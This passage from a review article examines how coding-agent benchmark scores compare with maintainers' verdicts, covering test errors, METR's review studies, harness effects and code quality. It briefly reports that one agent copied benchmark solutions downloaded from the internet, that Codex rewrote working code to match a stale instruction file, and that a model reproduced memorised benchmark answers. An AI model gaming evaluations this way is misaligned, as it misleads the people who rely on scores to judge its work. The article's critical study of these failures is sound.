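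In one issue, the task was to make Django pass a database password to another program through a function that accepts only text. The original test used a text password. When a new test used a number, 25 accepted patches failed because, unlike the human fix, they did not convert the number to text first. A critic might reply that passwords are normally text and that the issue did not mention converting them.

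This objection matters for the whole study, because tests written with the reference patch in view may reject valid alternatives. Yu and colleagues checked all 500 tasks by hand and found 53 in which the new tests required something specific to the reference patch. They corrected those tests before reporting the main results. Excluding the 53 tasks reduces the number of rejected patches to 1,683, or 15.2%. Yu and colleagues call 53 out of 500 a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, point out that this is a share of tasks. The study does not measure the share of correct patches that the new tests reject.

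The number of faults an audit finds also depends on how thorough it is. An earlier method, UTBoost, rejected only 105 of the same 11,041 patches.

A small check on another set of tasks suggests how often people would agree with such verdicts. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes an audit of SWE-Gym, a collection of coding tasks for training agents, in which Claude and GPT models looked for accepted patches that were wrong. Two of the researchers then judged 15 patches that the models had labelled wrong, without seeing the label. One agreed with the models on 10 patches and the other on 12. Human reviewers also disagree with one another. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which 35 professional developers gave five independent judgements on each of 189 patches, and all five judgements agreed on only 118.

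Faults in the software around the tests sometimes produce wrong verdicts. Wu and colleagues report that repairs to the software that reads SWE-bench's test logs changed the outcome for 79 patches in SWE-bench Verified. Benchmarks that grade speed have the further problem that running times vary between computers. In *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) reran the reference patches of three such benchmarks on four types of cloud machine. The patches met their benchmark's own standard for a real speed-up in every run on 411 of 498 tasks in SWE-fficiency, 39 of 102 in GSO and 11 of 140 in SWE-Perf. The median reference patch in SWE-Perf changed the running time by 0.03%, so small random variations could hide the gain.

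### How errors in both directions affect a score

Suppose that a share q of an agent's patches are correct. The tests accept a share s of the correct patches and a share f of the wrong ones. Then:

observed score = sq + f(1 − q)

A score can be nearly right even when the tests are unreliable on individual patches. If 60 of 100 patches are correct, and the tests accept 90% of the correct patches and 10% of the wrong ones, they accept 54 correct patches and four wrong ones. The score is 58%, two points below the true rate of 60%, although the tests misjudge ten patches by rejecting six correct ones and accepting four wrong ones.

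The errors cancel when the tests accept as many wrong patches as they reject correct ones, which happens at q = 0.5 with these rates. An agent that is right 10% of the time would score 18%, and one that is right 90% of the time would score 82%. Lax tests therefore matter most for weak agents, which produce many wrong patches, and overly strict tests matter most for strong ones. This may partly explain why OpenAI, which studied the failures of strong models, found so many overly strict tests.

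The formula also shows how a benchmark can rank the worse of two agents higher. Suppose f is 0.1 for both. The first agent writes correct patches 65% of the time but rarely guesses the names the tests expect, so its s is 0.85. The second writes correct patches 60% of the time and usually guesses the names, so its s is 0.95. The first scores 59% and the second 61%, although the first writes more correct patches.

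VentureBeat reported on a May 2026 attempt by the company Datacurve to measure how often SWE-bench Pro's tests give the wrong result. Datacurve ran ten model set-ups three times on each of 30 random tasks and had a language model judge every patch. According to the judge, the tests rejected 24% of correct patches and accepted 8.5% of wrong ones. At these rates, an agent that was right 60% of the time would score 49%, and a perfect agent would score 76%. Since OpenAI recorded a score of 80.3%, the rates cannot hold for every model across the whole benchmark. The judge may have accepted too many patches as correct, or the strongest models may be better at guessing what the tests require. Datacurve also has an interest in the comparison because it makes DeepSWE, a rival benchmark for which it reported error rates of 1.1% and 0.3%.

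### Contamination

A benchmark is contaminated if a model has seen its tasks or solutions during training. Wu and colleagues treat this as a separate problem from bad tests, since either can occur without the other. OpenAI used one model to prompt three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about SWE-bench Verified. Each of the three could reproduce the human fix or exact details of the task text for some tasks. Contamination matters most when a test requires something that the task text leaves out, because a model that has memorised the solution can supply it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Its written reasoning on one of them stated that a later version of Django had added a setting called `edit_only`, which the tests required. Newer or private tasks reduce the risk, but a lower score on them does not prove that a model had memorised the old ones,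 since the new tasks may be harder.

In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) argues that every leaderboard should publish an audit trail. The trail would include audit results, the hidden requirements that the tests assume, checks for leaked solutions, and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. This would let readers see how much of a score depends on disputed tasks.

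### Properties that no repaired test would check

If someone repaired a benchmark completely, so that s was 1 and f was 0, the score would equal q, the share of patches that behave as the task requires. It would still not reflect faults like the duplicated formatting rule in the library example. Gorinova and colleagues observe that hidden tests also give no information about an agent's choice of abstractions or how well its code fits the project's architecture.

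## Experiments in which maintainers review code that passed the tests

Someone has to read the code to find faults that no test would catch. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, has run two experiments comparing test results with people's verdicts on agents' patches for real issues. METR's own staff graded 15 patches in a pilot in August 2025, and maintainers recruited by METR reviewed 296 patches in a larger study in March 2026.

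### The 2025 pilot

METR's *Research Update* tried to explain why experienced developers had worked more slowly with AI tools in one of its trials, even though agents were doing well on benchmarks. The researchers took 18 issues from that trial. Fifteen came from stdlib-js, a large JavaScript library, and three from Hypothesis, a Python testing tool. The projects' own developers had needed between 20 minutes and four hours for each issue, with an average of 1.3 hours.

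An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet then attempted each issue in the repository as it stood before the human fix. It had a basic harness with tools for viewing and editing files and running commands, and it could not see the human author's tests. The researchers excluded the several runs in which it found the human solution on GitHub. In the rest, its code passed all the human tests 38% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 19 points.

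The researchers picked one run per issue at random and had time to read 15 of the 18 patches, four of which had passed the tests. They looked for five kinds of fault and counted a patch as mergeable only if it had none. Every patch had at least three kinds of fault, so none counted as mergeable.

| Fault | Patches that failed the tests (11) | Patches that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
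| Too few tests written for the new code | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below the project's standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting, style-check or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of quality, such as verbose or brittle code | 64% | 50% |

Apart from faults in core functionality, the patches that passed had roughly the same faults as those that failed. Four passing patches are too few for a firm conclusion, but there is no sign here that an agent that gets the core functionality right also gets the rest right.

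One of the passing patches added a function to stdlib-js that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting an emoji. The human author had written 26 tests for it, and METR judged the agent's version functionally identical to the human one. But the agent ignored a function in the library that already counted the symbols, and it added redundant checks on the inputs. It also wrote too few tests, and its documentation was below standard. METR estimated that a person would need 15 minutes to fix these problems.

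Across all 15 patches, the estimated repair time averaged 42 minutes. For the four that passed the tests, it averaged 26 minutes, about a third of the 1.3 hours that the original work took. These are rough guesses that METR's staff made by comparing each patch with the human fix. Neither the projects' maintainers nor the original authors helped grade the patches.

The set-up may explain some of the faults. The agent was instructed to run the project's style checks, and three of the four passing patches still had formatting or similar errors. But the instructions did not mention the project's documentation, so the missing documentation is weaker evidence about what the model could do. METR also points out that both projects are large and mature, with stricter standards than much other software.

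The pilot is too small to show how often test-passing patches are mergeable. With none of four patches acceptable, the true rate could still be as high as about 60%.

### How the 2026 study worked

Parker Whitfill, Cheryl Wu, Joel Becker and Nate Rush carried out the larger study for METR. They emailed maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified and recruited four: two from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one from Sphinx, and one from pytest (a tool for running tests). These three projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. Agents' test scores on the 95 were close to their scores on the full set, so these issues were probably not unusually hard or easy.

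The patches came from runs that Epoch AI had already made with one harness and five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR's researchers deleted stray debugging files, which the agents had not been told to remove. They then uploaded each patch as a pull request to a private copy of the repository, restored to its state before the human fix. The human fixes in this sample were mostly small, changing about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500 in the pilot.

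Maintainers reviewed every uncorrupted patch that had passed the tests, a total of 265 across the five models. The other 31 of the 296 patches are probably the failed ones that maintainers read as a separate check on the tests. In the main analysis, METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests.

The maintainers reviewed each patch on GitHub as they would a normal pull request, with two exceptions. They had no continuous integration, because it no longer worked with the old versions of the code, so METR told them the patches had passed automated tests. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, since nobody had asked the agents to write any. They accepted each patch or requested changes, gave a reason, and estimated the patch's progress towards being mergeable.

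The maintainers did not know who or what had written each patch. METR told them only that humans had written some of them. Because several models had attempted the same issue, the maintainers received the patches in waves, with no issue appearing twice in one wave. METR found no sign that maintainers judged later patches for an issue more harshly after seeing earlier ones. The acceptance rate rose by 1.6 percentage points per wave, which was not statistically significant.

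### The human baseline and the size of the gap

Reviewers disagree with each other, and the same reviewer may decide differently on another day. To measure the effect of this inconsistency, METR mixed in 47 of the reference patches, the human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of them. They rated about 85% of the 47 as at least four-fifths of the way to being mergeable. Many of the rejections were therefore over small matters.

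METR divides every acceptance rate by 0.68, the rate at which maintainers accepted the human reference patches. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its normalised rate is 34 ÷ 68, or 50%, so they accept its patches half as often as the reference patches. METR leaves the test scores unchanged because every reference patch passes the tests.

On average, the normalised acceptance rate was 24.2 percentage points below the test score, with a standard error of 2.7. The standard error is how much an estimate would typically vary by chance, and an effect more than about twice its standard error is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Without normalisation, the gap was 34.9 points.

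The two gaps imply that, on average, agents passed the tests on about 58% of issues and maintainers accepted their work on about 23%, or 33% after normalisation. Let T be the average test score and M the average acceptance rate, both in per cent. Then T − M = 34.9 and T − M/0.68 = 24.2. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives M(1/0.68 − 1) = 10.7, so M is about 23 and T about 58.

This also explains why accounts of the study differ. Maintainers refused about 61% of the patches that passed the tests. After normalisation the figure is about 42%, which METR rounds to "roughly half". *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human*, an article on the trade site LeadDev, reported a refusal rate of between half and two-thirds, which fits the figures before normalisation.

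Dividing by 0.68 involves an assumption. It treats reviewers as sometimes refusing good patches but never accepting bad ones. Suppose instead that they accept a share e of the bad ones, and that a share g of the test-passing patches are as good as the reference patches. Then:

observed acceptance = 0.68g + e(1 − g)

With observed acceptance at 39%, the share of patches that are good (g) is 58% if maintainers never accept a bad patch (e = 0) and 51% if they accept 10% of bad patches (e = 10%). METR's extra check suggests that e is small, since maintainers accepted a test-failing patch for only one of 27 issues. But patches that fail the tests may have obvious faults, and reviewers may accept patches with subtler faults more often.

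METR's confidence intervals don't account for uncertainty in the baseline, the acceptance rate for human work. With 47 patches, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 54% to 80%. Recalculating with those two values gives a normalised gap of about 16 or 29 points, so the gap remains, but its size is less certain than the published standard error implies.

If the tests wrongly rejected many good patches, METR's assumption about failures made the agents look worse than they were. This may have happened, since OpenAI's audit found many overly strict tests in the same benchmark. The effect is probably modest, though. Agents failed about 42% of the issues, so if maintainers would have accepted one in ten of those patches, the acceptance rate would rise by about four points.

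The gap appeared in all three projects but varied a great deal.

| Project | Reviewers | Normalised gap, in points (standard error) | How much faster test scores rose than acceptance, in points a year (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn | 2 | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx | 1 | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |
| pytest | 1 | 43.1 (5.2) | 23.7 (10.5) |

Sphinx and pytest each had a single reviewer, so the data cannot show whether pytest has higher standards or its reviewer was stricter. The two scikit-learn maintainers divided the patches at random instead of both judging the same ones, so the study has no direct measure of how often two maintainers of the same project agree.

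METR concludes only that it is a mistake to infer from a score of 60% that an agent can resolve 60% of real issues. It accepts that benchmarks are informative and help in comparing models. It does not claim that agents cannot write mergeable code, and it thinks better prompts and more elicitation would probably remove many of the faults. It also does not claim to have compared agents with people on equal terms.

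### Why maintainers refused the patches

Maintainers could give three main reasons for rejecting a patch: its core functionality was faulty, meaning that it did not resolve the issue or had a bug; it broke other code; or it had code quality problems, such as verbose code or departures from the project's conventions.

The maintainers found many bugs and breakages in patches that the benchmark had counted as correct. Better tests could in principle have caught these problems, but they would not have prevented the rejections for poor quality.

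The mix of outcomes varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more faults in the core functionality of its passing patches. Maintainers accepted only slightly more patches from Claude Opus 4 than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although Opus 4 produced working but poor-quality patches for many issues on which 3.7 Sonnet had failed the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in quality. GPT-5 was well behind the Anthropic models on quality, although its test score was similar to that of Opus 4.

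In LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026), Simon Ritter of the Java company Azul attributes rejections for quality largely to maintainers' personal opinions about style. Comparing against the reference patches controls for some of this, because the same reviewers judged them. METR also tried a more lenient standard, counting a patch as a success if its reviewer judged it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, and the gap before normalisation was still 23.8 points. Small disagreements about style therefore explain part of the gap, but not most of it.

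### Time horizons by tests and by maintainers

METR is best known for expressing an agent's ability as a time horizon, the length of task on which the agent succeeds half the time. A task's length is the time a person would need to do it. METR's regular estimates come from about 230 tasks, and each model usually attempts each task eight times (METR, 2026). Researchers fit a curve that shows how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and the horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

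The 2026 study applied this method to the SWE-bench issues twice, using the test results and then the maintainers' decisions.

| Model | Test-passing patches | Horizon by tests | Horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
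| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the horizon measured by tests is six or seven times the horizon measured by maintainers' reviews. The ratio looks more dramatic than the gap in acceptance because success falls fairly slowly as tasks get longer, so lowering the whole curve by about 30 points greatly shortens the task length at which success drops to 50%.

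METR warns that these horizons are less stable than its regular ones. SWE-bench gives only broad ranges for how long each issue takes a human, such as 15 minutes to an hour, and METR had to replace each range with a single value (30 minutes in that case). The issues also vary little in how long they take, so researchers often have to extend the curve beyond the data to find where it crosses 50%.

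Another problem with the maintainers' column is that METR describes fitting the curve to merge decisions and mentions no normalisation. If it used the raw decisions, an agent had to reach 50% on a scale where merged human work reaches only 68%, which would shorten every horizon in the column. The figures support METR's conclusion that horizons are much longer when based on tests than on maintainers' decisions, but they don't justify dividing METR's regular time horizons by seven, because those come from different tasks with a different range of lengths.

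### Whether merge rates improved

METR found that the normalised acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score. The standard error was 5.5, so the result falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. A growing gap would mean that benchmark progress increasingly overstates progress in usable work, whereas readers could correct for a constant gap by subtracting it from the latest score.

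The difference also depends on which models are in the sample. Without GPT-5, the sample includes only models that led the benchmark when they came out, and the difference shrinks to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn the difference reverses, and acceptance rises faster than test scores. METR calls the evidence for a slower trend in acceptance weak.

*Are LLMs not getting better?*, a March 2026 post on the blog Entropic Thoughts, drew a much stronger conclusion from the same data, that language models had not become better at programming for over a year. Looking only at the acceptance rates, its author saw a possible step up in late 2024 and no improvement after that. The author based the conclusion on a comparison of three descriptions of the five points: a rising line, a single step and a constant. The test left out one model at a time, fitted each description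 to the other four and used it to predict the missing one. The constant had the smallest average squared error, at 0.0100, compared with 0.0117 for the step and 0.0129 for the line.

After taking square roots, the errors are about 11.4 points for the line, 10.8 for the step and 10.0 for the constant. Each model attempted only 95 issues, so chance could easily shift its normalised rate by six points. The 1.4-point difference between the best and worst descriptions is therefore too small to choose between them. The constant also had a smaller error than the step, although the author thought the step might be real. This suggests that five data points are too few for the method to detect a change of this size.

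Readers who replied to the post raised other problems. The five models come from different product lines. Three are Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet models, one is its larger Opus 4, and one is OpenAI's GPT-5. The time horizons based on maintainers' decisions rise from two minutes to six and then eight across the Sonnet models, but Opus 4 and GPT-5 do not fit this pattern. A merge decision is also all-or-nothing. If a patch has three faults and the next model removes two of them, the acceptance rate stays the same, although the maintainer has less to fix. METR's account of why maintainers rejected patches supports this, since Opus 4 turned failures into working but untidy patches with little gain in acceptance.

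Several readers objected that, in their experience, models released in late 2025 and early 2026 were plainly better. The post's author had anticipated this objection, noting that people had said the same throughout 2025, when acceptance rates barely changed, and that nobody had since measured newer models as carefully as METR had. The author is right to ask for evidence, but these points do not show that progress had stopped. METR's two estimates of the trend imply that normalised acceptance rose by about 18 points a year and test scores by about 28, both with wide margins of error. The data fit slow improvement at least as well as no improvement.

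### Differences from an ordinary review

The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas the reference patches had already been reviewed and revised. The gap therefore doesn't measure how far agents are behind people. The experiment is still a fair test of what a SWE-bench score means, since that score also comes from one attempt without feedback. Testing whether instructions or a chance to revise would close the gap requires other experiments.

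The lack of continuous integration could have affected the results in either direction. In an ordinary project, a style checker would have rejected some patches before a person saw them, and the agent might have corrected them. Without such checks, maintainers may have blamed an agent for trivial errors or missed faults that the checks would have found. Human patches went through the same process, so normalisation removes some of this effect. The instruction to overlook missing tests favoured the agents, because all four test-passing patches in the pilot lacked adequate tests.

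The issues were also old, so a maintainer who knows how the code has developed since may reject a fix that would have been acceptable at the time. This could be one reason a third of the reference patches failed. The age of the issues may also have helped the agents, because the human solutions had been public for years and OpenAI later showed that models could reproduce some of them.

METR admits that its blinding was imperfect, because a maintainer might remember a reference patch or recognise an agent's style. If maintainers were more lenient with human work they remembered, the 68% approval rate is too high and the normalised gap is too large. But remembering a patch cannot have guaranteed approval, because maintainers still refused 15 of the 47 reference patches.

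Prejudice against AI-written code would also widen the gap, and some maintainers do act on suspicion. Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, examined pull requests that maintainers had flagged as low-quality AI output. The reasons ranged from failed builds to just "looks AI to me", and most maintainers gave no reason. Because the study includes only flagged pull requests, it cannot show how common such prejudice is. Roy (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, reports a survey of 239 people with code review experience, who did not treat AI authorship alone as grounds for refusal, though they may act differently in practice. A better test would give maintainers the same patches with the authorship labels swapped at random.

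### Standards that may change

Many code quality rules exist to help the people who will later read and change the code. In the pilot, METR considered whether these rules might matter less once agents do most of that work. Agents type faster than people, cost less per hour and have memorised more, so they may cope with code that a human team would find unmanageable. METR thinks this is somewhat unlikely, because tests, documentation and tidy code become more useful to anyone as a project grows. It still lists changing standards as a limitation of the 2026 study.

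*The End of Code Review* (2026) goes further and argues that agents can replace human inspection altogether. Part of its evidence is the rise in SWE-bench results, from about 1.7% with GPT-4 to more than 70% for the best agents in late 2025. This part of the argument is circular, because those results show only that patches pass tests, and METR's maintainers found serious faults in patches that had passed. Projects that merge agents' code without human review would provide better evidence, if researchers followed the code long enough to count the bugs and measure how much work later changes took.

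Changing standards would not close the whole gap. If projects stopped caring about style and duplication, maintainers would no longer reject patches for code quality, but a patch that leaves the bug in place would still be useless. Some quality problems would also keep affecting agents. In the library example, an agent that later changes the rule for phone numbers has to find both copies, as a person would.

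The projects under most pressure have so far changed how they ration reviewers' time. *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (Lamb, 2026) describes this at Apache DataFusion, an open-source database engine whose open pull requests grew from about 300 in the summer to 500 by mid-October. One account opened 12 in under three hours. Lamb used to give every contributor a careful review because he took a pull request as a sign of real effort. He now tries to match the reviewer's effort to the author's. He still sees many AI-written changes that are correct but solve the wrong problem or treat only a symptom, so he has not concluded that the code needs less scrutiny. He knows of no valuable production system that agents have built and maintained without substantial human review.

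The people in Roy's survey were more willing to review AI-written work if it had a limited scope, a rationale based on the project, and checks beyond continuous integration. They also wanted someone to answer questions and take responsibility after the merge. METR's reviewers saw only the code, so a patch they accepted might still not get reviewed in a busy project at the end of 2026.

A maintainer's approval also doesn't guarantee that code works. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined agents' pull requests that were meant to make software faster. Of the 30 merged pull requests the researchers measured, 18 delivered the improvement by their criterion, and nine produced no significant gain or made the software slower. Speed is harder to judge by reading code than most properties are, so the failure rate for ordinary bug fixes may be lower. Still, METR's 68% standard is based on maintainers'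 approval, and some of the patches they accepted may not have worked.

### How far the results have aged

The newest model in METR's study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025, and no one appears to have published a repeat of the study with models from 2026. The estimate that maintainers would refuse roughly half of test-passing patches therefore applies to agents that are at least 14 months old, on a benchmark that OpenAI has since abandoned. It is not a sound estimate for current agents, but it is still good evidence that test scores and maintainers' decisions can differ widely.

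Joel Becker, who co-wrote the study, expected its figures to date quickly. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, he commented that capabilities were doubling every three to six months, so even a tenfold shortfall would soon disappear. At that pace, the maintainers' horizon for the best model would grow from eight minutes to 50 in about eight to 16 months, or by early 2027 at the latest. This assumes that acceptance by maintainers improves as fast as the measures behind Becker's figure, which the study could not establish. Test scores would also rise in the meantime, so the gap between the two measures could remain just as wide.

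People who review such code report improvement, though not uniformly. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, de Icaza (2026) estimates that 80% of the pull requests to his terminal library now involve AI. He writes that AI fixes have gone from wrong or superficial to roughly right over the past year. Andrei Maxim, a Ruby developer whom LeadDev interviewed in March 2026, had noticed fewer silly errors but no doubling of code quality between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Neither reviewed blind or kept a count.

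The closest thing to a repeat of METR's experiment is FrontierCode, a benchmark for which maintainers write the grading criteria in advance. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, cite METR's finding as one reason for building it. In Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. A patch scores zero if it fails any criterion the maintainer considers essential. Otherwise it gets a weighted score of up to 100%. Since no patch can score more than 100%, Opus 5.5 must have met every essential criterion in at least 45.5% of its attempts.

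That figure is not comparable with METR's 23% or 33%, because the tasks are larger and the criteria are applied by tests and language models rather than by a maintainer reading each patch. The standard may also be higher than in ordinary review, because in 80% of the tasks the reference solution differs from the change the project merged. This is partly because the audits found overlooked faults in the original changes. Cognition sells a coding agent, Devin, so it has an interest in how people measure such agents. Its results show that the best models of late 2026 still often miss requirements that maintainers set, but they do not show what share of test-passing patches a maintainer would now accept.

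## Experiments that change the agent's instructions, tools or chances to revise

METR expected that better prompts and more elicitation would remove many of the faults its maintainers found. Other researchers have varied the harness, the instructions and the number of attempts, but nearly all measured success with tests.

### One model in nine harnesses

Terminal-Bench gives agents tasks to carry out by typing commands, such as compiling a program or finding out why one fails. Gorinova and colleagues list nine entries from its leaderboard that all used Claude Opus 4.6. Their scores ranged from 58.0% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness, to 79.8% with a harness called ForgeCode. Terminus 2, the plain harness that comes with the benchmark, scored 62.9%.

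The model was the same each time, so it cannot explain the range of almost 22 points. The 58.0% is the score of a whole system, Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, under one time limit and on one version of the tasks.

Better engineering does not explain the whole range either. According to Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update*, ForgeCode's agent had several times downloaded a solution from the internet and copied it into its own instruction file. The maintainers rescored those attempts as failures, but it is unclear whether the 79.8% includes that correction. At the low end, faulty tasks had lowered Claude Code's score. After Terminal-Bench (2026) repaired 28 of the benchmark's 89 tasks, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 gained 12.1 points, the largest gain reported for any pair of agent and model. That would put it at about 70%.

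Time limits also affect scores. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, found that GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in OpenAI's Codex than in Terminus 2 under the standard limits. When they allowed up to 32 times as long, most of the gap disappeared. For the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, it shrank from 30 points to five. Codex had mainly made the models faster, which matters to a programmer waiting for the result but much less to one who leaves the agent running overnight.

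On the repaired tasks, the Terminal-Bench team ran six models both in their vendor's harness and in Terminus 2.

| Model | Vendor's harness | Terminus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 83.4% | 78.2% |
| Claude 5 Fable | 83.1% | 80.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9% | 74.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69.7% | 66.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.7% | 70.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.3% | 74.4% |

Each score has a margin of error of two to three points, so chance could explain several of these differences. Newer models have raised scores by larger amounts. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) gives Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 87.64% in Terminus 2, over 21 points higher than Opus 4.7 scored in the same harness five months earlier.

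### Harness effects compared with chance

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, compared the effect of switching an agent's harness with that of rerunning it in the same harness, since an agent that attempts the same tasks twice will pass some of them only once. They ran seven models in three harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, with no internet access. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching harness changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same as rerunning in the same harness. On 391 of the remaining tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 95.1% in Claude Code, 93.4% in OpenCode and 93.1% in mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model a single tool.

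Some pairings of model and harness did affect scores. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored eight to nine points lower than the other two harnesses, apparently because it did not continue responses that had hit the length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent on the hardest tasks. A developer who picks a harness because it did well with one model may therefore get worse results than expected with another model.

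Two statistical studies also find that the model matters more than the harness. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) compares 10 models and 10 harnesses in overlapping combinations. It attributes 81% of the variation in agents' ability to the model, 14% to the harness and 5% to the pairing, but the harness's share could be anywhere from 2% to 39%. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) covers three open models in three harnesses, and finds that the model explained 2.7% of the variation in whether an attempt succeeded, the harness 0.3% and the task 32%. The model and harness shares are much smaller in this study because they are measured against all the variation between attempts, including the difference between easy and hard tasks.

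A poor harness can lower a model's score by many points, for instance by cutting off its answers or using up its time, but established harnesses now tend to produce similar pass rates. They differ more in cost and in how they fail. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two models in three harnesses on 50 tasks. Pass rates differed by at most eight points, while the amount of text processed per solved task differed by a factor of 40.

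In that study, OpenHands and OpenCode had the same pass rates, 50% with one model and 46% with the other. But OpenHands submitted plausible but wrong solutions on six tasks with the first model and eight with the second, while OpenCode submitted none and more often ran out of time. A reviewer has to find the error in a plausible wrong patch but can easily see that a run that timed out is unfinished.

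### Weak elicitation and tuning to the benchmark

When elicitation is weak, a benchmark score underestimates what a model can do. In an example from *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. The lower score underestimates the model's ability by at least 9.5 points.

Tuning an agent to a benchmark makes its score overstate the results a user will get. A developer can try many prompts on the same tasks and keep whichever scores best, and some of that gain will be specific to those tasks. The *LemonHarness Technical Report* (2026) gives an average of 91.76% for GPT-5.5 on the repaired Terminal-Bench, compared with 83.4% in Codex on the public leaderboard. The harness's makers ran this test themselves, and although the improvement may be real, measuring how much of it carries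 over would require tasks they had never seen. Training can also make a model depend on a particular harness. Liu and Han cite a finding that models trained on records from one harness lost as many as 29 points in another.

Both biases can affect the same agent. If its developers have tuned it to pass tests but nobody has told it to follow a project's conventions, its test score will be too high and its merge rate lower than it could be. This may explain part of the gap that METR measured.

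### Giving agents a project's conventions

Many projects now include a file, often called AGENTS.md, that describes the project's layout, style and rules to agents. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) tested four coding agents with and without such files. Developer-written files slightly raised the share of tasks solved and model-written files slightly lowered it, but neither change was statistically significant. Both kinds increased the cost and the number of steps. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) found no gain in correctness on three Python projects, but it could have missed effects smaller than 10 to 15 points.

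The files may still make patches more mergeable. Both experiments counted correct solutions, but a style guide mostly covers matters that tests don't check. The first study also found that agents generally followed the instructions in the files, so a maintainer might well prefer the resulting patches even if the same number pass.

Following instructions can also do harm. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) describes an experiment on 40 projects in which the instruction file AGENTS.md contradicted the existing code. Claude Code's choices matched the code 7.5% of the time and Codex's 0.8%. Adding one sentence that told agents to follow the code largely corrected what had looked like poor judgement, raising these figures to 94.4% and 88.3%. Codex rewrote working code to match the outdated file in 20 of 80 runs without the added sentence, and the project's original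 tests then failed in 17 of those. It rewrote no existing code when the sentence was included.

### Making agents extend their own code

Most benchmarks discard a patch once they have scored it, so an agent never has to work with its own earlier decisions. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) has 36 problems, each with three to eight rounds. Each round starts with a new specification and the code from the round before, and the agent never sees the tests. In one problem, the agent first writes a tool that searches Python files. Later rounds add other languages, searches based on the structure of the code, and automatic corrections. An agent that scatters Python-specific rules through the program in round one has a lot to rewrite in round two.

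None of the 15 models completed a whole problem. The best, GPT-5.5, passed every test in 14.8% of the 196 rounds. This standard is strict because tests from earlier rounds still apply, so one early mistake can make a model fail every later round. Counting only each round's new tests, GPT-5.5 passed 28.1%.

Orlanski and colleagues also measured the quality of the code. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicated or match a list of wasteful patterns. Erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. To calculate it, they count the independent paths through each function and multiply by the square root of its number of lines:

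weight = paths × √lines

Erosion is the share of a program's total weight that comes from functions with more than 10 paths. For example, a function with four paths and 25 lines has a weight of 20, and one with 16 paths and 100 lines has a weight of 160. A program made up of these two functions has an erosion of 160/180, or 0.89.

Erosion rose over the rounds in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded a program's main function from 38 lines to 240 over eight rounds by adding near-identical branches for each new option. Agents' code had an average erosion of 0.68, compared with 0.34 in 473 human-run projects. The comparison with human code is rough, because the researchers based some of the wasteful patterns they looked for on agent-written code, and because a round of new features is not the same amount of work as the changes between two sampled commits.

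The researchers then added instructions that listed the kinds of bloat to avoid, much like a reviewer's checklist.

| Model | Instructions | Rounds fully passed | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Basic | 11.2% | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | With list | 11.2% | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5.4 | Basic | 10.7% | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5.4 | With list | 9.2% | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.5 | Basic | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
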